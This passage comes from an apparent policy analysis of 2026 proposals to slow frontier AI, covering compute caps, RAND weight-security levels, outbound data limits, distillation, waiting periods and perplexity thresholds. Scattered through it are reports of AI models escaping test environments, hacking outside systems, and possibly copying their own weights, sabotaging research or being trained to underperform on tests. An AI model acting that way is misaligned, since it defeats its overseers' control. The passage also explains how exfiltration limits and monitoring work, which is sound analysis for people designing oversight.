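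With stronger measures, they think auditors could hold the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat. The effect on a cap depends on whether that is 6 per cent of the company's total compute or of the amount it reports. If it is 6 per cent of the total, a company that reported 15 per cent for capabilities could use 21 per cent, which is 40 per cent more than the cap. If it is 6 per cent of the reported amount, the error would add less than one percentage point. In the first case, a company growing fourfold a year could recover about three months of its 13-month lag by cheating.

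### Where safety research ends and capabilities research begins

Reserving a fixed share of compute for safety research requires distinguishing it from capabilities research, and the two often overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to produce answers they prefer, came partly from researchers working on alignment. It also made chatbots useful enough to sell. A model that follows instructions more reliably is usually both safer and more capable.

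How a company classifies research that helps both safety and capabilities can change its reported safety share more than a real change in effort would. Suppose 6 per cent of a company's research compute goes to work that helps only safety, and another 10 per cent to work that helps both. The company could report 6, 11 or 16 per cent, depending on whether it counts none, half or all of the mixed work. Anthropic chose a strict rule for work that helps both equally, so the 6 per cent it reported is probably not inflated. A company trying to meet a legal minimum would have good reason to choose a looser rule.

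Dean and Larsen's rule is at least as strict as Anthropic's, since any gain in capability puts a project under the cap. They admit they can't define capabilities research crisply, but they think this matters little as long as a company can't get large capability gains from compute it labels as something else. The rule makes cheating harder, but it also means that a method for making models both more honest and more useful must compete with projects that only raise capability for the capped 15 per cent. A company would probably favour whichever earned more, so some of the most practical safety work might lose.

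Legal compute thresholds raise a related problem, because a developer might leave out extra safety training if it would push a model over the threshold. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) look for ways of counting compute that prevent gaming without discouraging companies from reducing risk. Dean and Larsen avoid part of this problem by putting monitoring in its own category, so a company can watch its models more closely without using up its allowance.

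The AI Futures Project proposed a way to avoid deciding which research counts as safety research. It expects most research to mix safety with other aims, and it thinks companies will always know more about their own projects than a regulator does. Under its August plan, a company could therefore use its required safety compute for anything, provided it published the code and results. A company that used this compute to improve its models would bear the whole cost but share the gain with its competitors.

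Companies would not want to use their best models and methods in published experiments, so the safety research might concern systems that differ from the ones they deploy. The AI Futures Project would let auditors approve exceptions to the publication requirement, for example for code that reveals how a model is built. It would first set the minimum safety share at about 5 per cent of compute, low enough to do little harm if a company spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it to 25 per cent once the rules worked.

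Even then, it expects published safety research to advance capabilities somewhat. In its modelling, spending 25 per cent of compute on this research raises capability as much as spending another 5 per cent on capabilities research would. Its plan gives capabilities research only 5 per cent, so this doubles the effective amount.

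## Protecting model weights where other plans would limit compute

Reserving compute for safety research does little good if a rival can steal the leading model and catch up at once. Alignment-first plans therefore depend heavily on protecting model weights from theft, whereas plans built on compute limits try to deny rivals the chips they need to build a dangerous model.

### Why a thief gains so much

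*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, explains that stealing a model's weights spares a thief the cost of training it, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4. To use the model, the thief then needs only its architecture, or how its parts fit together, and enough compute to run it. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 11 trillion words of output.

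A thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. A company can monitor customers who use a model on its servers, block dangerous answers and close accounts. It cannot do any of this with a stolen copy running on someone else's computers.

The argument for securing weights instead of limiting compute is that if nobody can steal the weights, the developer keeps its lead and can use some of it to proceed cautiously, and its safeguards apply to everyone who uses the model. Rivals could still train their own models, but they would need their own chips and methods and would probably finish later, so denying them chips would be less urgent.

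### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. One of the cheaper tools is a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. The experts estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, and RAND defined a security level (SL) for each class.

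| Level | Attackers it should withstand | An example of what it adds | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Login that requires more than a password | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, never on laptops | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult | 2 |
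| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave | 4 |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | Weights kept on a network with no outside connection, except when serving customers | 8 |

Security that stops criminals may not stop states. Eight of the 38 attack methods were probably infeasible for the attackers at SL3 and below but feasible for states. RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. SL5 is difficult partly because a model serving customers has to be connected to the internet. A first version of a standard for SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026.

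The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed most about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some experts wanted to reduce access to the weights to no more than a few dozen people, but others considered this unnecessary or impractical.

### How a limit on outbound data works

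A frontier model's weights take up terabytes of storage, so a developer can slow their theft by limiting how much data leaves the computers that hold them. If the weights total 2 terabytes and the limit is 100 gigabytes a day, a thief who used the entire limit would need 20 days to send them out.

The delay gives the developer time to notice the theft. If its monitoring has a 10 per cent chance of detecting it each day, the thief has a 12 per cent chance (0.9^20) of going undetected for the full 20 days. If the limit were 1 terabyte a day, the theft would take two days and the thief's chance would be 81 per cent. A thief could also shrink the weights by storing each number less precisely, which usually makes the model somewhat worse. If the weights were a quarter of the size, the theft would take five days under the original limit, and the thief's chance would rise to 59 per cent.

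Limiting outbound data is harder when a model serves customers. Suppose each server of eight chips writes 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes a token. It sends out roughly 3.5 gigabytes a day, so a cluster of 25,000 chips sends about 11 terabytes, more than five times the size of the weights. A limit of 100 gigabytes a day for the whole cluster would shut the product down.

The developer could instead limit each server to sending 10 gigabytes a day, so a thief who controlled one server would need 200 days to copy the weights. But a thief who controlled 100 servers could send a different part of the weights from each and finish in two days. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would be extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive. The limits are easiest to justify on clusters that don't serve customers.

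They also don't stop someone from carrying the data out of the building. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, according to 80,000 Hours. They planned to train a model there on rented chips and fly home with it. Two terabytes fit on a single drive, so RAND's higher security levels also call for guards, searches and a ban on unauthorised devices.

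### What developers have promised and built

Anthropic's *Frontier model security* argued in July 2023 that developers must protect frontier models far more strongly than companies protect other commercial technology. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published two months later, defined the ASL-3 standard. The company put those protections into effect in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so as a precaution, although it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including "preliminary" limits on outbound data. It expected to tighten these limits until a thief who had broken into much of the system would still find it very difficult to take the weights before being caught.

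An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. In its fuller report on the standard, Anthropic adds that the limits forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, and that it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

According to the report, the standard covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees with basic abilities, and untargeted attacks by state-sponsored groups, but excludes nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders. It therefore comes closest to SL3. The standard was not designed to stop a determined effort by the Chinese state, the rival that Anthropic most often cites when it argues for protecting the American lead.

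Anthropic's February 2026 policy did not close this gap. Anthropic explained that it had left its levels above ASL-3 largely undefined and had come to think that one company might be unable to meet them alone, citing RAND's judgement of SL5. The July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), makes separate recommendations for the whole industry. These call for security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for AI that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for AI that can automate research in fields such as AI itself.

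Anthropic itself promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and to complete "moonshot" research projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that if the industry-wide recommendations describe what safety requires, anything less from Anthropic is presumably insufficient. Anthropic argues that a careful developer that stopped to meet the higher standard could fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research, leaving the least careful developers to set the pace.

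The policy also makes an exception for developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime, who would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. Strong common rules would therefore reduce the need for weight security, just as weight security is supposed to reduce the need for compute limits.

By late 2026 Anthropic had set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. Mathur reported that the company planned to move more research into similar environments to protect its methods as well as its weights. It was also replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company's stock-market listing prospectus attributed a delay in pre-training to stronger safeguards against theft. The prospectus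 warned that such measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made similar but less detailed promises. METR describes information security as a common element of the published safety frameworks, including theirs. Around the time RAND's report came out, OpenAI told VentureBeat, for the article *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, that it gave outsiders its most capable models only through an online interface, so that the weights and source code "remain controlled". The interface keeps customers from getting the weights, but it does not protect the weights from someone who breaks into the servers.

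### The level developers have reached

Outsiders mostly have to infer how secure the developers are. In a talk called *Security*, the researcher Lisa Thiergart said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, although she expected this to become less common. RAND's SL2 already rules out this practice. One of Anthropic's first two security workers, both part-time in 2022, gave a talk called *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Anthropic has since invested far more in security, and 5.2 per cent of its employees worked on security or related tasks by May 2025.

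The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* makes the most specific challenge to Anthropic's standard. It argues that because customers can use Claude in many regions through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the weights must be in many of those companies' ordinary data centres. According to the post, Anthropic probably can't monitor who enters these data centres or check access logs that the companies couldn't alter.

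Someone on Anthropic's side replied that the threat described was outside the policy's scope, and doubted that any of these companies had a team whose job was to steal from partners. The post's author disagreed, citing the policy's list of attackers, which includes corporate espionage teams. Anthropic also says it requires outside partners to apply equivalent controls, such as approval by more than one person and audit logs. The author never inspected the data centres, so the post describes a plausible weakness but does not prove a breach of the policy.

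*Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown how well AI can find software flaws, concludes that frontier companies' security does not match the capabilities of the most advanced models they use internally. It also warns that such a model could become an insider threat, for example by trying to copy its weights out of the company.

The incidents of 2026 support part of this concern. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal test environments, and some hacked into outside systems. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) mentions intrusions into government websites in the United States and Australia. Several developers failed to isolate systems they believed they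 had isolated, and restricted clusters also depend on isolation, though these incidents don't show that any weights left a company.

Anthropic's own figures are harder to interpret. Amodei wrote that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that AI tools were finding problems on a similar scale across the industry. The count doesn't show how many were serious. Fixing them is an improvement, but the company either had thousands of undiscovered weaknesses when it activated ASL-3 in 2025 or introduced them later.

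The evidence suggests that the best-protected developer is somewhere near SL3, though there is reasonable doubt about whether it fully meets that level. None of these sources claims that any developer has reached SL4. The substitution argument requires at least SL4 to stop theft by a state, so it describes a goal more than the present situation.

### Distillation through the front door

Even perfect protection against theft would not stop distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. To collect the training data, the competitor only has to send the stronger model many questions and record its answers and reasoning. RAND counts distillation among its 38 attack methods, but most of the security measures above don't affect it, because the competitor gets the answers by using the product.

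According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic says that the Chinese technology company Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. If each answer ran to 1,000 words, that would be roughly 0.9 terabytes of text, or 10 gigabytes a day, which is a tenth of the outbound limit in the earlier example. It would also look like ordinary customer traffic.

RAND's SL3 includes a limit on how many answers each account can get. With a limit of 1,000 messages a day, a distiller on this scale would need about 1,700 accounts. The developer would then have to work out which accounts belonged together without blocking genuine customers.

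Anthropic competes with Alibaba, so its allegation calls for some caution. The number of messages also doesn't show how many were used to train a model, and some may have come from programmers' ordinary use.

The Institute for Progress estimated that distillation closes roughly half the gap between American and Chinese models, and 80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* allows a rough check. On that scale, four times the compute is worth about 0.23 points, or six and a half months of progress at the pace between GPT-4 and GPT-5. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, an advantage that would be worth about 13 months. Distillation equal to a fourfold increase in chips would therefore offset half of that advantage.

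The arithmetic is consistent, but it doesn't show that distillation is the cause. Talented researchers, better training methods and published research could also narrow the gap, and their effects are hard to separate. 80,000 Hours itself credits DeepSeek with getting more out of fewer chips. If the estimate is roughly right, though, a developer could protect its weights perfectly and still lose half its lead.

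### What else secure weights leave open

Competitors can also discover the same methods themselves or learn them from a departing employee. A later RAND report extends the five levels to algorithmic insights and finds these insights "far harder to contain" than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's expertise. Weights are terabytes of data that a company can keep in a few places, but an engineer can remember an architecture. Isolated research clusters may slow such leaks but can't prevent independent discovery. Matching a given model also takes less compute each year as methods improve.

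RAND left openly released models out of its report because securing particular copies is pointless once anyone can download the model. According to 80,000 Hours, most Chinese companies release their best models this way. If those models trail the American frontier by about half a year, an American developer that secures its weights delays the spread of a dangerous ability by about that long. The delay can be useful, as when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, but the developer can't extend it by improving its own security.

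Weight security also places no limit on the company that owns the weights, which can still train a larger model, use it internally and let it improve the next one. A compute cap would restrict that company directly. This difference matters most for loss of control, where the danger comes from the developer's own model. Some security measures would still help, since limits on outbound data and two-person approval also make it harder for a model to copy itself outside the company. They would not stop it from sabotaging research or manipulating staff from within.

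### Thieves still need chips

How much a thief can do with stolen weights depends on how many chips the thief has. If each copy of a model needs eight chips, a criminal group that wants help with a weapon needs only those eight, which would rent for about $16 an hour at $2 a chip. Export controls can't realistically keep eight chips from such a group, so protection against this threat depends almost entirely on securing the weights.

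A state that wants to use the stolen model to speed up its own AI research needs far more chips. Ten thousand copies, the lower end of Hobbhahn's forecast for automated researchers in 2028, would require 80,000 chips. A million copies, the upper end, would require 8 million. The 80,000 chips are within the maximum that the alleged $2.5 billion diversion of servers to China could have supplied, but 8 million is more than half the H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered worldwide when Epoch AI counted them. Chip controls would therefore limit, but not eliminate, what a state could gain from the theft.

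Chip controls also lose much of their value without weight security, as Anthropic argued in its 2025 submission to the White House. Limits on chips reduce what a rival can do with a stolen or distilled model, and secure weights protect the advantage those limits create. This may be why the developer with the most detailed security commitments hasn't offered weight security as a replacement for export controls. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) repeats his earlier proposal that the United States seek cooperation on AI safety with China while "holding the line on export controls".

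## Slowing development by waiting periods and capability tests

Export controls and weight security hold back rivals, but they don't limit how fast the leading developers advance. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI began to ask for such limits on their own companies. They call this pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. Neither company proposes a cap on compute. Anthropic's most specific proposal is a waiting period before a new model may help build its successor. OpenAI's is a limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

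### The employees' letter

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range missiles. According to Scientific American, Anthropic thought a pause could hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed.

A month later, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that 1,171 of them eventually signed. They warned that automated research could speed up AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow the whole frontier at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not call for an immediate slowdown or say whether the tools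 should measure compute or something else.

The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division, so some of the people who set the pace of AI development would like a way to slow it down. The letter doesn't commit their employers to anything. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

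### Amodei's three steps

Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA* that Amodei still thought slowing AI was essentially impossible in January 2026, because autocracies would carry on regardless. By 12 September he had changed his mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

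Amodei thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not deceive people or act coherently on their own, and researchers would have learned little from studying them. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spend the time on alignment.

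His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

- *Embedded evaluators*: each frontier company gives a team of outsiders ongoing access like that of an employee.
- *Democratic coordination*: companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some useful agreements would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals.
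- *Global coordination*: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying them.

Anthropic committed itself to the embedded evaluators at once, and OpenAI followed. The other two steps need parties that neither company controls.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei takes the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. He considers them key to verifying any promise to slow down. Outsiders can see a data centre, but they need the company's internal records to learn when it finished training a model and what it then used the model for.

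The evaluator METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. About 80 per cent of the extra speed probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. These findings support Amodei's main reason for wanting to slow down, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public has to trust METR's reading of it.

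In his review of the second essay, Mowshowitz praised the commitment to evaluators but thought it had not fully held up in practice. The companies give evaluators access, but less than employees have, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei welcomed it, but InfoCom reports that he argued for a law, warning that the public would be at risk if even one company went back on its commitments.

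### Five principles for a law

Amodei outlined the law on 30 November in the second part of his essay. It has five elements:

1. *Risk assessment*: a developer assesses the danger before it trains an advanced model or uses one internally, as well as before release.
2. *Testing and auditing*: a government agency or licensed third party tests the model, and the government can block one it considers unsafe.
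3. *Embedded evaluators*: the law requires the access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised voluntarily.
4. *A speed limit on recursive self-improvement*: a new model may not help build a more capable one for a set period.
5. *Pacing*: when a model passes set capability thresholds and its safeguards have not kept up, the authorities can block its training or use.

Under the pacing rule, a government agency would set the thresholds, but Amodei has not said what they would measure. He wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply, and states to be free to pass stricter laws.

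Anthropic's lobbying has been less ambitious. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes a draft the company was promoting in October. Under it, only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and only if the model risked causing $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or injuries. A federal judge would decide. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, though an Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would revise that part. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), agreed with much of Amodei's essay but said he would judge Anthropic by the bills it supports.

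Mowshowitz doubts that risk assessments would restrain a company that only wanted to satisfy the law. He points out that Anthropic already has one framework for California's SB 53 and another for its own use. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that scientists can't yet reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. If they are right, case-by-case testing could lead to the approval of dangerous work.

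The AI Futures Project had considered a system of this kind in August. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would cap it. The group's example allows each company about 1 per cent a month. With three companies over 18 months, the total chance would be about 42 per cent (1 − 0.99^54). The group thought this could work better than any other option if assessors did it well, but that it was easier for companies to influence and for a hostile government to abuse.

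### The waiting period

In recursive self-improvement, each model helps build a better one, which then helps build the next one faster. Amodei compares a waiting period to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away. The waiting period interrupts the loop and gives people time to study a model before it helps build its successor.

Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait after training any model that "advances the frontier", according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

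If a developer takes 120 days to produce each generation of models and starts the next only when the last is ready, it completes about 3 generations a year (365 ÷ 120). A 60-day wait between generations lengthens the cycle to 180 days and reduces the rate to about 2.0 a year. A 90-day wait reduces it to about 1.7.

In practice, companies overlap their work on successive models. Anthropic calls a continuous, overlapping release schedule essential to staying at the frontier in its stock-market prospectus, according to Freedom Bunker. A company can also keep doing research with its previous model during the wait. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *w* days delays research by only *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days. With *s* at 1.5, a 60-day wait delays research by 20 days.

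| Wait | Generations a year if all work stops | Generations a year if the old model carries on (*s* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 2.4 |

If the new model made research three times as fast, the 60-day wait would delay progress by 40 days instead of 20. A waiting period therefore slows development most when each generation of models greatly speeds up research, which is when Amodei most wants to slow it. The wait has little effect when AI contributes little to research, so people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly have less reason to oppose such a rule, as the AI Futures Project observes.

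The project's own version is much stricter. Companies could use a model to improve AI only after a set period, perhaps nine months, had passed since it finished training. With a new generation every 120 days, their researchers would always work with a model two or three generations old. Companies would probably release models to the public before using them this way, which would give society more time to respond. The rule would also delay the point at which a model is capable enough to sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

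Andrew Yoon, who leads research at the safety nonprofit CivAI, called Amodei's waiting periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The table partly supports him. Even a 90-day wait removes only about a fifth of the generations if the old model can keep working, and a fixed wait does not limit how much better each generation is. Any further slowing would have to come from the power to extend the wait or to block a model under the pacing rule.

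### What perplexity measures

OpenAI published its own proposal the same day as Amodei's second essay. Altman and Brockman called for limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, and wrote that these limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. They would keep such limits even for perfectly aligned AI, because people might not be able to control something far beyond their understanding. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold.

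They thought the most promising basis for these thresholds was perplexity, alongside other tests. Pachocki had made the case eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how surprised the model is, on average, by the token that actually follows. The page *understanding perplexity in language model evaluation* gives the usual formula, in which *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct one:

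perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ *N*) × the sum of ln *p*)

If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4, the logarithms of those probabilities add up to −3.22, so the average surprise is 0.80 and the perplexity is e^0.80, or about 2.2. This is the same uncertainty as choosing evenly among 2.2 tokens each time. Researchers usually report the average surprise, which they call log-perplexity or loss. A better model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.85 and 0.5 would have a log-perplexity of 0.64.

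Pachocki reported several scores on OpenAI's internal code, which the company keeps out of training. The last column converts each score into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
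| Where Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

### Why perplexity might serve as a threshold

Ordinary tests become less useful as models master them. Pachocki notes that by the time of GPT-4, models had mastered most of the tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, whereas OpenAI has tracked perplexity throughout. A perplexity limit would also account for better methods. If a developer finds a way to get the same predictions from a tenth of the compute, a limit in FLOP becomes ten times looser, but a perplexity limit does not change. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that a METR employee, speaking for himself, therefore thought perplexity a much better guide for pacing than compute alone. Anthropic's 2023 testing rule similarly inferred effective compute from how well a model predicted text.

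Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. One candidate for the milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, since OpenAI finds more capable models harder to monitor. He thought this was urgent because AI might rapidly improve pre-training as early as 2027, faster than it improved alignment and monitoring. He had written in September that no laboratory could responsibly continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

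The proposal is still incomplete. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI did not say what the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Pachocki also did not specify how anyone would measure the required safety milestone, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

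### Where the measure fails

Pachocki admitted four faults in perplexity as a measure. Companies use different test data and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It doesn't reflect improvements made after pre-training, especially longer reasoning. And nobody knows the lowest score possible, since some text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, smaller improvements in the score will represent larger gains in intelligence.

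Comparing models is difficult even on identical text, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's model divides 1,000 bytes of code into 250 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.80, and another divides it into 300 tokens with 0.70. The first model predicts the code better, despite its worse score per token, because its total surprise is 200 nats and the second's is 210. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested reporting surprise per byte instead, which is 0.29 bits for the first model and 0.30 for the second.

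Microsoft avoided the problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text with OpenAI's tokenizer. The model scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. So two companies can compare scores if they cooperate, but OpenAI had to share its private test data and might not do so for every rival.

Missing gains from reasoning is the more serious gap in a perplexity limit. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same perplexity. Yet GPT-5, released between them, was already far more capable than GPT-4. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity would have missed nearly all of that progress. Perplexity has become more informative again since GPT-5.3, as OpenAI's pre-training improved, but companies could shift effort back to reasoning if only pre-training were limited.

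Developers also can't use a perplexity score to predict which abilities a model will have. Pachocki says he doesn't know what will emerge at 0.68 to 0.70. A limit in that range would give developers a reason to pause and examine the model, but they would still need other tests to find out what it can do.

### Waiting periods, perplexity limits and compute caps compared

| | Can outsiders check it? | How could a company game it? | Whom would it bind? |
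|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Only with access to internal records | Label capabilities work as safety; use an unfinished version of the model | Anthropic now; American frontier developers under Amodei's law |
| Perplexity limit | Yes, if they can run a shared test on the model | Make the model predict the test text badly; rely on reasoning | Nobody yet |
| Compute cap | Partly, from chips, buildings and power use | Improve algorithms; distil other models; hide chips | Every developer in the countries that agree |

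A compute cap is the easiest of these measures for outsiders to check, because large training runs need large, visible buildings. Outsiders cannot tell when Anthropic finished a model or what work it then gave the model. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as capabilities and which as safety, and that it publishes no log for outsiders to examine. Evaluators embedded in the company could provide much of the missing information, and the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to recognise AI research in a model's activity. A perplexity test needs less access, but the evaluator has to know that the company has supplied its best model.

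A limit would give companies a reason to raise their models' perplexity, which they would usually want to keep low. A developer could leave code resembling the test text out of its training data, making the model score worse without making it much less capable elsewhere. The AI Futures Project expects similar tricks with ordinary capability tests, where companies might train models to underperform. It suggests that auditors fine-tune the models on the tested tasks and use AI to search the company's research for signs of such training.

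A compute cap can include the computing power used for reinforcement learning, which a perplexity limit doesn't capture, but it can't account for better algorithms, which perplexity partly reflects. Using both would leave fewer gaps than using either alone, though neither limits the computing power a model uses to reason after training.

Voluntary rules bind only the companies that adopt them. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for restraint. Amodei's law would cover American companies at or near the frontier, but its effect on the companies behind them depends on how Congress words it. If the wait applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's does, a company a few months behind could use each new model immediately and close the gap. The law would not cover foreign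 developers. Compute caps also need other governments to agree, but the countries that control the chip supply have some leverage over those that refuse, whereas waiting periods and perplexity tests involve no comparable supply to control.

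## Why these authors give compute a supporting part

Outsiders can check a compute cap more easily than a waiting period or a perplexity limit, yet the company leaders who now want to slow AI down don't ask for one. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei said in his November essay that he would rather block models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety than cap computing power. Over the years, he and others have given several reasons for leaving compute limits out of their plans or giving them a minor role, and their critics have suggested less flattering ones. Most of the stated reasons are objections to any slowdown, and only some are specific to compute limits.

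### What anyone would do with the time

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks the pause would have helped little, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks a delay would be useful now, because he sees today's models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, agrees that work on controlling AI is now short of time rather than chips, energy or money.

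Greenblatt reasons similarly in his roadmap for a company with a short lead. He proposes that the company save most of its delay until AI can greatly speed up safety research.

The best reply is that some preparations take years and don't need a capable model. Between 2023 and 2026, governments could have registered chips and trained inspectors, and companies could have worked towards the security levels that RAND thought none of them could yet reach. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) counts better security among the main benefits of slowing down, because a lead is worth little if rivals can quickly steal it. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 wrote that nobody had the tools to slow the whole frontier, and an earlier start might have produced some of those tools.

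Amodei's argument explains why he saw no use for a slowdown in 2023. He says it no longer applies, so it can't explain why he now prefers other limits to a compute cap.

### Rivals who would carry on

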